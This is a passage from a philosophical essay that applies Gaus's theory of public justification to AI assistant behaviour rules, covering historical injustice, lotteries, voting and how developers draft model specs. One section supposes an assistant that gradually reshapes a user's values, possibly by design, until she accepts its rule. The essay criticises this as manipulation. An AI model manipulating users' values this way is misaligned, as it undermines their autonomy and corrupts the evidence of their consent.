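If the complaint doesn't count, Gaus has to defend its exclusion. He could say Members rank proposals before any of them is in force, when M2 has no history to object to. But he doesn't judge rules by their content alone, since a candidate gains authority only when people converge on it. If it matters that people follow M2, Gaus needs a further argument that it can't matter why they came to follow it. He could insist that only present facts count, but many people reject that view, including anyone who thinks a stolen painting should go back to the owner's family.

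Gaus also cannot have Members bracket the complaint, as they bracket Ben's temptation to make money from candid photographs, because the complaint comes from person I's own sense of justice.

A better defense is that person I would lose by rejecting M2 today, and her refusal wouldn't undo the dismissals. Without a shared rule about photographs, she could no longer hold anyone to taking down a picture she objected to. Her refusal would also be directed mostly at people who didn't impose M2. When person G asks her to remove a picture, G is relying on a rule that person A forced on both of them. A generation later, the people who hold one another to M2 may include nobody who forced it on anyone. Jeremy Waldron argues similarly about stolen land in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), holding that an arrangement that began unjustly may become just when circumstances change.

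*Legitimacy, Democracy and Public Justification* (Rossi 2013) supports the opposing view with a forceful example. Rossi reads Rawls as holding that justifiable norms become legitimate only if they also develop within a society's own democratic culture. On this reading, equally justifiable norms imposed by a foreign invader would not be legitimate. For Rossi, public justification is attractive because it preserves something of the value of voluntary participation in institutions that people can't avoid. He argues that Gaus's version, in the work before *The Order of Public Reason*, isn't voluntaristic enough to do this, because recognizing a good reason is different from choosing to act on it.

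The invasion example is persuasive partly because the invader is still present. A citizen who follows the norms is also submitting to the army that brought them. If the army left a century ago, and the descendants of both sides now hold one another to the same norms, it is much less clear that the norms lack authority. Rossi could reply that by then people have made the norms their own, which is the element of will he was asking for. But then the norms can become legitimate despite their origin, which Gaus could mostly accept.

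The defense from present losses therefore gives person I a strong reason to put up with M2's history, but it doesn't show that the history is irrelevant. Anyone who argues that 16 will usually be greater than *h* is weighing the complaint, and so accepts that it counts. Gaus can keep most of his conclusion this way, but he has to give up the unqualified version of step 6.

The defense is even weaker for many AI behavior rules, because people lose little by rejecting them. Even a modest grievance about D's history could outweigh the predictability that Ben gets from D. The developer that imposed D also still exists and can profit from it, so Ben can't say that the people relying on D had no part in imposing it. A rule about when assistants report crimes is closer to Gaus's case, because people could lose a good deal of protection by rejecting it.

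### When power produces the acceptance

Person A's dismissals changed what people did but not their values. Power can also affect the values and beliefs by which people judge a rule. The English philosopher Bernard Williams addressed this with his "critical theory principle" in the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. Suppose a ruling family controls the schools and teaches every child that God chose it to rule. Its subjects may sincerely believe this, but their belief is no evidence that the family has a right to rule.

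Person I's complaint is a reason against M2, whereas Williams's principle only removes apparent support for the family's rule and leaves open whether anything else supports it. If the subjects would have accepted the family anyway because it kept the peace, the family might still have authority without the support of the schoolbooks.

Gaus needs Williams's principle less than a theorist who relies on what people actually accept does, because moderate idealization should remove many of the false beliefs a ruler has taught. But idealization starts from the real person's evaluative standards, and power can shape those too. A man raised to value obedience above everything else could reason well from that value to the authority of whoever raised him. He would pass Gaus's test, but Williams's principle would still give grounds for discounting his acceptance.

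It is hard to say when power has "produced" an acceptance in the relevant sense. Parents and teachers influence everyone's values, and if every value with a cause were suspect, people would have nothing left to judge by. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggests asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. Someone who learns that her parents taught her to value honesty will usually go on valuing it. The family's subjects might well change their minds if they learned why the schoolbooks were written as they were. This test suits Gaus's theory because it relies on the person's own judgment. But sufficiently thorough conditioning could defeat the test, since the obedient man might learn exactly how his upbringing worked and still approve of it.

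### Four histories of rule A

Williams was writing about coercive power, especially that of states, and neither he nor Gaus applied these ideas to AI. The ideas can still help sort the ways an AI behavior rule might come into force. Take rule A, under which an assistant gives a contestable view to anyone who asks. Ana prefers D to A, but she ranks A above unspecified behavior. What objection to A could she raise based on its history?

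If the developer tossed a coin between D and A, she would have little to object to, because a coin toss doesn't favor anyone or change anyone's mind. She might find it too flippant a way to decide how millions of people will hear about assisted dying. But she couldn't complain that the developer ignored an impartial reason for D, because she has accepted that there isn't one. She might say that someone should have asked her, but that is an objection to who decided, and it would apply equally if the developer had thought hard and chosen D.

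Suppose instead that A spread because early users liked it. The first assistants to follow A attracted students and programmers, other developers copied those assistants, and A was the norm by the time Ana's religious community began to use assistants. Again, nobody forced anything on her. But early users may share outlooks, in which case early popularity is more likely than a coin toss to keep favoring the same people. If fair coin tosses settled ten such rules, the chance that all ten would go against Ana would be about 0.1 percent. If early users had a 90 percent chance of favoring the side she opposed on each rule, and the rules were independent, the chance would be about 35 percent.

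Ana could reasonably resent a long run of losses like this, and her complaint would resemble the demand for meta-fairness. But it wouldn't be a good reason to rank A below unspecified behavior. No single rule caused the run, and removing A would leave the other nine rules in place and make the assistant less predictable. Her complaint is a better reason to consult people like her before the next rule spreads.

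In the third history, the developer pays phone makers to install its assistant as the default, most people never change the default, and A comes with the assistant. In 2024, the court in the American antitrust case over internet search found that Google had paid more than $26 billion in a single year for default placement and similar arrangements. Ana may feel that the developer bought her as a customer without asking her.

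Ana's complaint is about how the assistant reached her phone. Under the baseline of unspecified behavior, the developer would still have paid to put the assistant there, so the payments can't make A worse than no rule. The same payments would also have spread D if the developer had chosen D. If they were unlawful or unfair, Ana has a case against the developer and perhaps for a screen that asks users which assistant they want, but not yet a case against A.

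It would be different if somebody had paid to spread the rule itself. Suppose a campaign group that wanted machines to give moral opinions secretly paid every major developer to adopt A. Ana could then object to A in particular, and the objection wouldn't apply to unspecified behavior. Since she gets only a little predictability from A, that objection might be enough to defeat the rule. Ben, who likes A best, could regret the payments and still accept the rule.

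In the last history, the assistant itself persuades people to accept A. In this version of the example, Ana at first ranks A below unspecified behavior, so A is ineligible. She then uses an assistant that follows A, and when she asks whether it should give opinions at all, it argues that it should. After some months she ranks A above unspecified behavior, and A enters the eligible set. Unlike in the other three histories, the process that spread the rule has also changed whether the rule passes the test.

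Whether Ana's new ranking counts depends on how the assistant changed her mind. If it gave her false figures about what assistants do without a rule, moderate idealization removes the figures, and A is ineligible again. If it gave her a good argument, her acceptance should count. Perhaps it pointed out that a frightened person who gets only a survey of views may look for an opinion somewhere worse, and Chi confirmed this from calls to her telephone line. Read literally, Williams's principle would still exclude Ana's acceptance because the assistant produced it. His question about understanding gives a more sensible result. If Ana learns that the developer trained the assistant to defend A, she can check the argument again without the assistant's help and keep her view if it holds up.

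The hardest case is one in which the assistant gave Ana no argument. She asked it for opinions so often that she gradually stopped minding what machines did to people's consciences. Her Member of the Public now starts from different evaluative standards, and reasoning well from them won't restore the old ones. If she would want the old ones back on learning what had happened, her acceptance of A shouldn't count. If she wouldn't, we can't use Williams's question to distinguish her from someone who has simply grown more relaxed with experience.

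In the *Précis*, Gaus includes protection from manipulation among the basic rights that people have reason to want simply as agents, and he says that they must take these rights as given when they justify anything more specific. If the developer designed the assistant to wear down objections like Ana's, the developer violated a right that comes before any choice between D and A, and couldn't then use the result as evidence that A is acceptable to her. This argument doesn't apply to a gradual, unintended change that came about through ordinary use.

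A developer could learn something about such changes by comparing the assistant's users with people who had never used it. It would have to give the non-users the same facts and arguments through some other channel, then see whether they accepted A at the same rate. If users accepted A at a much higher rate, their acceptance would be poor evidence that A was eligible, though experience might explain part of the difference. The comparison would become harder as the assistant spread, because fewer people would remain uninfluenced by it.

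## Whether the selection needs a fair procedure

Someone can object that a rule wasn't properly chosen even if nobody imposed it. Suppose a stray settings file puts D in force, so the assistant sets out the main views on a moral question without giving its own. Ben prefers A, but he can't say that anyone forced D on him. He can also accept step 2 of Gaus's argument, that D and A can't be ranked against each other from an impartial standpoint. He might still think that the ways of choosing between them can be ranked from such a standpoint. If two patients have equal claims to the last dose of a drug, there is no reason to favor either, but there is a good reason to draw lots rather than let the stronger one grab it.

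### Ways to choose between D and A

Ana and Chi prefer D to A, and Ben prefers A to D. A majority vote would select D, while a coin toss would give each rule an even chance. In what the American legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar (1984) called "lottery voting", everyone casts a ballot and one ballot, drawn at random, decides the matter. Amar proposed it for electing legislators, so that a candidate with 60 percent of the votes would have a 60 percent chance of winning. If Ana, Ben and Chi used it, D would have a two-in-three chance of being selected.

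Under early adoption, the result depends on who moves first. Suppose the first person to use an assistant picks its rule, and the other two accept it because they want a shared rule. If all three are equally likely to be first, this is equivalent to drawing one of their ballots at random. But if Ben buys every new gadget and is first nine times out of ten, his preference will usually win.

| Method | Chance of D | Chance of A |
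|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Randomly drawn ballot | 67% | 33% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Early adoption, all equally likely to be first | 67% | 33% |
| Early adoption, Ben first nine times in ten | 10% | 90% |

These differences disappear in Gaus's game with nine people, where four people prefer each rule and E's coin decides the outcome, as it would in a majority vote. Drawing a ballot or tossing a single public coin would also give each rule an even chance. In the game, everyone moves at the same time and counts equally. So a reader who finds the outcome acceptable may be responding to the fairness of the process rather than to Gaus's claim that the process doesn't matter.

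### Lotteries

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends lottery voting as a democratic alternative to majority rule. Lottery voting responds to what people want and gives each voter an equal chance of deciding the result. Majority rule can leave some people without influence. If five people out of nine always vote together, the other four get their way only when the five happen to agree with them.

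Saunders mentions Luxembourg, which had no voting power in the European Economic Community of 1958. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could make a difference only if the others supplied exactly 11, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. If the members had drawn one of the 17 votes at random, Luxembourg would have had one chance in 17 of deciding.

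Saunders also describes a society in which three-quarters of the people always want the cheaper option and one-quarter will pay for beauty. They face four decisions, such as whether to plant trees. Under majority rule, the lovers of beauty lose all four. With coin tosses they can expect to win two, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. With drawing one ballot at random for each decision, they can expect to win one, though they still have a 32 percent chance of winning none. Saunders thinks that fairness here calls for proportional results, and that proportional chances may be the best available approximation.

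The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) that fairness alone can't explain the authority of democratic decisions. He calls a coin toss the "epitome of fairness" between two alternatives, but assumes that people would have no strong moral reason to obey political decisions made this way. He concludes that democratic authority must come partly from something else, which he takes to be a tendency to find better answers than a random choice would.

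This is a good argument about tax rates, if some rates are more just than others. It has much less force against a coin toss between D and A, because if step 2 is true, there is no better answer to find. Gaus also doesn't need the coin toss to give Ben a reason to go along with D, because that reason has to come from Ben's own standards.

Estlund's argument does apply to the earlier question of which rules are eligible. Ana has a defeater against V, the rule under which the assistant volunteers moral verdicts, but a coin toss between V and D could still select V. Drawing a ballot at random could too if Ben were allowed to write in V, his favorite, because V would then have one chance in three. People therefore need to reason about which rules are eligible before they choose among them by lottery.

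If choosing by chance within the eligible set does no harm, Gaus's defenders would probably welcome a lottery that everyone can inspect. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) discusses the public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, used a lottery to allocate school places. He argues that when people have equal claims to something, equal chances can substitute for those claims, and that a lottery keeps out unjust influences. This can be a reason to construct a lottery rather than rely on a "natural" one that people suspect of bias. Early adoption is a natural lottery in this sense, and it favors people who can afford new technology.

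Gaus could reply that Ben's only claim is not to be held to a rule he lacks sufficient reason to accept. Ben would then have no claim to the eligible rule he likes best, so he would not be owed a lottery ticket as a substitute for it. Gaus could add that lotteries are a poor way to establish social morality. If a few people drew lots over how long friends may keep borrowed books, hardly anyone would follow the result, whereas gradual convergence selects a rule and establishes the practice at the same time.

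The point about borrowed books doesn't help much with an AI behavior rule, because a developer can put the winning rule in force the same day. Ben also doesn't have to claim a right to A. He can say that his preference should count for no less than Ana's, and since a lottery is easy to run, even this modest consideration favors it over an accident nobody can inspect. But a lottery could be the better method without being necessary, so Ben would still need to explain why D lacks authority over him if nobody held one.

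### Whether procedures are as disputed as rules

Gaus's main reply is that people disagree about procedures much as they disagree about rules. If Ben knows that the other two outnumber him, he will like the coin toss best, then the drawn ballot, then the majority vote. Ana and Chi will rank the three methods in the opposite order. The drawn ballot is everyone's second choice, but that isn't enough to select it, just as being everyone's second choice among the rules wasn't enough to select A. If the three vote on which method to use, Ben can ask why they are voting, and any other procedure for choosing the procedure would raise the same question.

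Someone who didn't know which side she was on would have a 67 percent chance of getting her way under majority rule, 56 percent with a drawn ballot and 50 percent with a coin toss. These odds seem to supply the impartial ranking that Gaus says is missing, but Members of the Public are not behind a veil of ignorance. The calculation also covers only one decision, so someone who expected to be in the same minority every time would have little reason to be persuaded by it.

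Gaus's own conditions might still rule out the worst procedures. If his reversibility condition applies to procedures as well as rules, Ben can't support early adoption on the grounds that he knows he will be first. Without that knowledge, he would expect a one in three chance of getting A from early adoption and a one in two chance from a coin toss. The condition would exclude Ben's head start, but it wouldn't settle the dispute between votes, ballots and coins.

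Ganghof reaches a similar result from a principle in Gaus's 1996 book, where democracy served as the umpire. Under that principle, inequalities in the power to make law need a conclusive justification. People reasonably disagree about every proposed inequality, so equal procedures are the default. Ganghof therefore treats disagreement as a reason for an equal procedure, whereas Gaus had treated it as an obstacle to choosing any procedure. Ganghof focuses on majority rule but leaves open whether other fair procedures are sometimes better.

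By 2011 Gaus no longer relied on this principle, and Ganghof thinks that dropping it had a serious drawback. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. If Switzerland protected everyone's basic rights before then, Gaus's later theory seems to imply that its all-male electorate was one acceptable system among others, and that the demand for women's suffrage was a disputable preference. A Swiss woman in 1960 may well have preferred that system to having no political authority at all. It would be strange to conclude from this that she had no valid complaint about how the country made its choices.

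Gaus replies that no democratic procedure is uniquely justified. But he says the same about rules, and he still allows accidents of history to select a rule. Matthew Lister sees no reason why they couldn't also select a procedure: "History may be justificatory for choice procedures just as much as for rules."

Gaus accepts much of Lister's objection, since he extended his argument about history to political systems. On that view, people who have long settled things by majority vote don't have to prove that voting is better than drawing ballots, so they don't need another procedure to choose between the two. Lister's objection shows that a democratic procedure can be justified in the same way as a rule, but not that every rule has to be chosen by such a procedure.

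A fair procedure matters most where people already have one that covers the question. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi belong to an association that runs its own assistant and always votes on its rules. A stray settings file puts rule D in force, and the secretary refuses to hold a vote because everyone finds D acceptable. Ben can reply that she is breaking the association's voting rule, which has the same kind of authority that she claims for D. He couldn't make this complaint if the three had no such procedure. Users of a commercial assistant can make it only if some public body has power over the developer.

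### Who may settle a detail

In an older tradition, whether someone was entitled to choose matters more than how she chose. In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas describes two ways human laws derive from natural law. Some are conclusions from it, as a ban on killing follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others are determinations (*determinationes*), which fix details that reason leaves open. For example, natural law requires a community to punish wrongdoers but doesn't set the penalty. Aquinas compares the lawmaker to a builder who has to give the general idea of a house a particular shape.

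The legal philosopher John Finnis developed this view in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). When several solutions to a common problem are reasonable, he argues, a community can settle on one only by unanimity or by authority, and unanimity is rare. The authority's choice can bind people even though another choice would also have been reasonable. A driver must obey a speed limit of 30 even if 32 would have been just as sensible. By the same reasoning, a body with authority over an assistant could choose D without having to prove to Ben that D is better than A.

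Unlike Gaus, Aquinas thinks that a determination gets its force from human law alone, and that only the whole people, or someone who has charge of them, may make law. Nobody decided on a stray settings file, so on this view it can't be a determination. But Aquinas also thinks custom can acquire the force of law, because people's repeated actions reveal what they think and want. D might gain authority this way if millions of people built their habits around it.

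Finnis comes even closer to Gaus. He thinks that if people will in fact follow someone's word, this is normally enough to give her authority to settle such questions for the common good, however she came to hold that position. So this tradition doesn't provide an argument for a fair procedure, but it adds to Gaus's view the requirement that whoever settles the question should be acting for the community.

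Kantians object to letting anyone bind others just because people will follow her. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant considers someone who claims unowned land and so tries, by his choice alone, to put everyone else under a new duty to stay off it. Kant holds that only a will that unites everyone's, not one person's, can make law for others, even if the boundary is in a sensible place. If an executive picks D for everyone, Ben's Kantian complaint is that a private person has made the choice for him. The complaint would apply equally if she had picked A, the rule he prefers.

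Gaus would answer that Ben's reason to follow D comes from his own values, not the executive's will. But Ben's values make both D and A acceptable, and he has to live with D rather than A because the executive chose it. The Kantian therefore has a point about deliberate choices by one party, but the objection is harder to apply to a coin toss or gradual convergence, where nobody's private will selects the rule.

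Kant thinks the claims people make before they have public institutions have provisional force, and that people have a duty to set up institutions that can make those claims conclusive. A Kantian could similarly say that people may have to respect, for now, a rule that took hold by accident, but that they should be able to confirm or replace it together.

### Deciding together

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) expects citizens to disagree even when they argue from the same political values. He says they should then vote for the position they sincerely think most reasonable. The result binds everyone, although Rawls regards it as reasonable, not necessarily true. Someone who loses such a vote can see that the others gave reasons and counted everyone's vote equally. They would get no reasons if a coin toss chose the rule, and no vote either if the rule came from a settings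 file left in place by accident. However, Rawls was writing about constitutional questions and basic justice, and few rules for chatbots are that important.

In *Convergence and Political Autonomy*, Paul Weithman asks what a democracy must be like to realize Rawls's ideal of public reason. He objects that convergence theories neglect political autonomy, which citizens have when they govern themselves together. Each citizen might have her own reasons to accept a law even if the citizens did not make it together.

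Neufeld (2018), in *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy*, argues that full political autonomy requires that citizens take part in political decisions as rough equals and that the reasons behind fundamental decisions be acceptable to them. Neufeld compares this to three friends who host a party. Each intends that they host it together, and they fit their plans to one another's. Three strangers who happened to bring food to the same park might have just as good an afternoon, but they wouldn't have hosted a party. According to Neufeld, citizens act together in this way when they share a policy of deciding fundamental questions by reasons they can all share.

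A fair vote wouldn't satisfy Neufeld if Ana based her vote on her faith. He criticizes systems that protect basic rights and hold fair votes but let citizens rely on private convictions. This makes his ideal difficult to apply to an eligible set, because if shared reasons favor neither D nor A, the three can't use them alone to choose. They could discuss all the shared reasons and then agree to toss a coin. Since they would have chosen the coin toss together, it isn't obvious that they would be less autonomous than if they had voted.

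Defenders of convergence reply that reasoning together doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. Van Schoelandt (2019), in *Convergence in the Political Liberal Community*, points out that people can share values such as freedom and equality but weigh them so differently that they pass a law some of them find oppressive. He is writing about what makes a society a community, not about political autonomy, but Ana could similarly say that discussing V in shared terms wouldn't help her much if she considered the resulting rule worse than none.

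The two ideals are compatible if people first exclude ineligible rules and then choose together from the rest. If people leave the choice to chance, defenders of autonomy can object that those people have missed an opportunity to govern themselves. This would be a real loss, but Ben may still have sufficient reason to accept D. Gaus could therefore admit the loss and still call D publicly justified.

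### A fair process that could change the result

People can't decide together about every rule they live by. Ganghof proposes that social evolution and democracy could complement each other. Members of the Public might accept a rule that spread unfairly, even by force, if a fair political process could replace it with another eligible rule. The process would not have to review every rule in advance.

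Such a process could also keep more rules eligible. In the earlier example, M2 is worth 16 to person I, so a grievance of 20 about its history would make it ineligible. If the chance to overturn M2 by a vote reduced her grievance to 10, she would again have sufficient reason to accept it. Ganghof makes the same point without the numbers and adds that a fair process has value in itself because it publicly expresses the equality of citizens in a way that social evolution can't.

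Majorities can be unstable. Suppose a third eligible rule, Q, has the assistant give its view only after the user has stated her own. Ana dislikes Q because it feels like confessing to a machine. Ben prefers A to Q, and Q to getting no answer. Chi thinks Q is best because callers would work out their own view first.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | D | A | Q |
| Ben | A | Q | D |
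| Chi | Q | D | A |

D beats A, A beats Q, and Q beats D, each by two to one. Whichever rule is in force, a majority wants to replace it. If the three vote between two of the rules and then between the winner and the third rule, the third rule always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome.

Ganghof answers that such cycles are less common in practice, because changing a rule takes time and effort and people tend to favor what they already have. He also sees some value in the remaining instability, since it shows the losers that the result isn't fixed against them. As long as the votes stay within the eligible set, nobody ends up with a rule she has sufficient reason to reject. Ganghof relies on a just constitution and a weak form of judicial review to keep them there.

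Whatever prevents constant change can also prevent any change. Ganghof accepts that attempts to reform the results of social evolution may be rare and hardly ever succeed. He thinks a fair process could help even then, but people would need some evidence that it could work. In his example from Germany, all the parties in parliament wanted to reduce the veto power of the second chamber, but the states used their constitutional veto to block far-reaching reform. A formal process that could not produce change in practice would do little to reduce person I's grievance.

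### Reform within the eligible set

Ben can accept D's authority and still campaign for A, just as person I could campaign for M1. Ana can't defeat his proposal by pointing out that D is publicly justified, because A would be publicly justified too if people adopted it. She needs a reason against the change itself, such as the confusion it would cause.

Gaus thought that lawmaking should be biased against new laws, since coercion needs special justification. Ganghof replies that the bias has no basis once everyone agrees that a proposal is eligible, because by definition every member prefers it to having no law. If all eligible proposals are equally justified, a procedure shouldn't make some harder to adopt than others. A rule that required a two-thirds majority to replace D but only a simple majority to keep it would favor D only because it came first.

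Some changes are easier to justify than a switch from D to A. If everyone prefers D+, which adds links to good sources, the developer can adopt it without overriding anyone. If new facts gave Ana sufficient reason to rank D below unspecified behavior, D would no longer be eligible, and the developer would be making a correction rather than choosing between acceptable rules. A change to V cannot be publicly justified, however many people want it, because Ana has a defeater for it.

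A political process can also make changes that individuals can't easily make on their own. Suppose all nine people in Gaus's game follow M2, and F, G, H and I would be better off if everyone followed M1. If only those four switch, F will soon want to go back, just as she left M1 in the original game, and the attempt fails. If E switches with them, the others follow, as they would have if E's coin had landed on M1. But while only those five follow M1, E's total falls from 48 to 24, and F's falls from 40 to 28. E isn't compensated for this loss, because she is no better off once everyone follows M1 than she was under M2.

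A vote could avoid the loss. If everyone expects the others to follow the result, they can all move to M1 at once, and nobody gains by not moving. F, G, H and I would still need E's vote to win, so majority rule wouldn't guarantee the reform. But it would let them seek the reform without anyone having to follow an unpopular rule first.

A developer can move everyone to a new AI behavior rule at once by changing the system, which creates a risk that the rules will change too often. Ana, Ben and Chi accept D and A over unspecified behavior partly because a rule makes the assistant predictable. If the developer switched between D and A every week, Chi could no longer tell her volunteers what a caller had probably heard, and she might find this little better than having no rule. A policy of alternating between two eligible rules can therefore be ineligible. A developer could prevent this by announcing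 changes in advance and keeping each rule for at least a year before reconsidering it.

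## Developers' choices that bind billions of people

Step 4 of Gaus's argument is that people converge on one rule in the eligible set. In his nine-person game, each player chooses a rule to follow every round, and a rule lasts only as long as players keep choosing it. Users of an AI assistant don't choose its rule. If a developer replaces D with A overnight, the assistant will start giving its opinion to anyone who asks, even though no user abandoned D.

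One release can reach hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Google claimed more than 750 million monthly users for its Gemini app that same month, and Meta had claimed a billion for Meta AI in May 2025. The companies count users differently and many people use more than one assistant, so adding the figures would overstate the total. By these counts, no single developer's rule reached billions of people, which would take several developers with similar rules.

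### Who writes the rules

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the *Model Spec* or propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says dozens of people have written parts of it and many more give input, including lawyers and communications staff. Anthropic credits the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author of its constitution for Claude, with large contributions from Joe Carlsmith and others. Both companies welcome comments from outsiders but don't give them a vote.

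OpenAI writes that models often operate where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and it doesn't claim that its staff can work out the right rule for every case. The quoted claim is close to step 2 of Gaus's argument, which denies that an impartial standpoint ranks the eligible rules, but it is weaker because people can fail to agree on an answer that is correct.

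If no impartial reason favors D or A, the developer may choose between them based on its own interests. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Newspapers are less likely to write about a chatbot that summarizes the debate on assisted dying than about one that endorses it, so a cautious company has a reason to pick D. It will have the same reason in similar choices later, so it could decide against Ben every time. He may still have sufficient reason to accept D, but he would be wrong to attribute the choice to bad luck alone.

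OpenAI's published notices list five revisions of the *Model Spec* between September 2025 and October 2026. The latest, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), reorganized the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, and removed most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed this guidance because it believed the form of an answer should suit each user's language, culture and preferences. The company therefore stopped setting a common default on many matters where people had little to gain from one.

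Another change in the same revision affects people who may never use the product. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the old and new texts similar overall, but OpenAI had moved its rule about controlling and reporting side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now set it aside. Mowshowitz passes on an AI model's assessment that this makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Even so, the rule concerns what an assistant does to third parties, and this is where people have the most to gain from a common rule. If Ben's assistant writes to his landlord, the landlord has a stake in that rule, but he had no part in changing it and can't escape the change by switching assistants, because the assistant is Ben's.

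### What developers learned by asking the public

After pilot studies with about 1,000 people, OpenAI tried a fuller version in 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third living in the United States. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the *Model Spec*.

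The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes, partly by having a researcher read the explanations and partly with an automated method. Its internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. In its September 2025 release notes, the company credited the exercise with several improvements to the chapters on safety limits and on seeking the truth.

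OpenAI acknowledges that it chose the requests itself, that it didn't show participants the final proposals, and that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users can't change.

The 80 percent figure measures which answers people prefer, not which rules they accept, so it does not establish public justification in Gaus's sense. A participant who agreed with most of the rankings might still have a defeater against a single rule. Nobody asked the participants to compare any rule with leaving the behavior unspecified. The sample was also small, with 1,000 people, or about one for every 900,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

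*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, describes Anthropic's best-known exercise in gathering public input. About 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The researchers built a constitution from statements that won support across different groups of participants, then trained a model on it. This model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

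This method comes closer to looking for an eligible set, because a statement that one group strongly opposed was unlikely to be included. But it leaves many questions open, because the researchers left out statements that divided the participants, such as opposing ones about whether individual liberty or the common good should come first. A developer still has to train its assistant to do something when the two conflict.

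### What the critics think is missing

The philosopher Iason Gabriel shaped much of this debate with *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), published before chatbots had a mass audience. He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and build it into machines. He considered several ways of finding such principles, including an overlapping consensus on human rights, a choice behind a veil of ignorance and methods for combining people's views.

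Five years later, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with principles that result from a fair process. They think this approach can meet the standard of public justification. They reject two common targets for an AI system, that it should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete and that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects.

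Like Gaus, Gabriel and Keeling want a rule that a developer can justify to people who disagree about values. For Gaus, the justification lies in each person's reasons for accepting the rule, while for Gabriel and Keeling it depends largely on the process that produced the rule. If a fair process would have selected D, but D was adopted because of a stray settings file, Gaus would still call it publicly justified as long as it was eligible. On Gabriel and Keeling's view, D would have the right content but would not yet have come from a fair process.

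Steingrüber and Baum explain why anyone would want a political process for choosing the rule. If a developer knew that D was the right rule, it could answer Ben's complaint by showing him the proof. But people don't know which moral theory is correct, whether there is a single correct answer, or how they would recognize it. This uncertainty leaves what they call a justificatory gap, which democratic approaches try to fill by giving everyone the rule affects a say in choosing it.

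The authors doubt that this works. Like Ganghof in his criticism of Gaus's umpire, they point out that people may reasonably reject any given procedure, so the procedure must itself be justified before it can justify anything else. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on rules too minimal to regulate an AI system. Somebody then has to add the details, and may still end up imposing them on others. The statements that Anthropic's researchers left out are a small example of this.

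Experts might instead fill the gap with a rule for decisions under moral uncertainty. Under the rule that Steingrüber and Baum discuss, a decision-maker weights each moral view by how likely it is to be right and picks the option with the highest weighted score. Suppose an expert thinks that Ana's view of conscience has a 60 percent chance of being right and Ben's view of good advice has a 40 percent chance. D scores 10 on Ana's view and 4 on Ben's, while A scores 5 on Ana's and 10 on Ben's. D wins by 7.6 to 7. If the expert gave the two views equal chances, A would win by 7.5 to 7. The method produces an answer, but one that depends on an estimate that Ana and Ben have no reason to share.

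Gaus's argument offers another way to fill the gap, although Steingrüber and Baum don't consider it. A developer wouldn't have to know the correct rule or hold a vote, because each person's own values would give her a reason to accept D. But the argument has a version of the same weakness. The more viewpoints a rule has to satisfy, the fewer rules are eligible, and those left may be the vague ones.

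In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) grants that a written constitution makes the general principles behind a model easier to inspect. But he thinks a constitution written by a private company has a "political community deficit". In his view, the company makes political choices for everyone else and asks people to trust it, whereas a legitimate authority draws on the shared life of a particular community. He proposes that the public in each jurisdiction help draft a constitution, and that all frontier models operating there be trained on it.

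In his 2026 article, Abiri separates this issue from alignment, the question of whether a system pursues the right goals safely. A perfectly benevolent system could still face a crisis of legitimacy if people did not accept its developer's right to set the goals. He points to social media, where people gained far more ways to speak but still asked why a few firms should govern speech. Meta responded by setting up an Oversight Board, which works much like a court. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's use of its power less arbitrary but can't justify its having that power.

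His evidence concerns people's beliefs, not the reasons Gaus asks about, but it bears on whether a rule can last. If millions of people see D as something a company imposed on them, they may refuse to treat it as a rule they can hold anyone to, even if their idealized counterparts would accept it.

Abiri's remedy also has a drawback. Steingrüber and Baum want several assistants with different rules, so that nobody is stuck with one. If every frontier model in a country had to follow the same constitution, Ben could no longer escape a rule by changing assistants. A public constitution could avoid this by leaving matters such as the choice between D and A to developers or users, but then it wouldn't settle who should make that choice.

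### When the same rule is everywhere

None of this yet explains why the number of people should matter, because Gaus's test applies to one person at a time. If Ben has sufficient reason to accept D when three people use the assistant, an increase to 900 million users doesn't by itself remove that reason.

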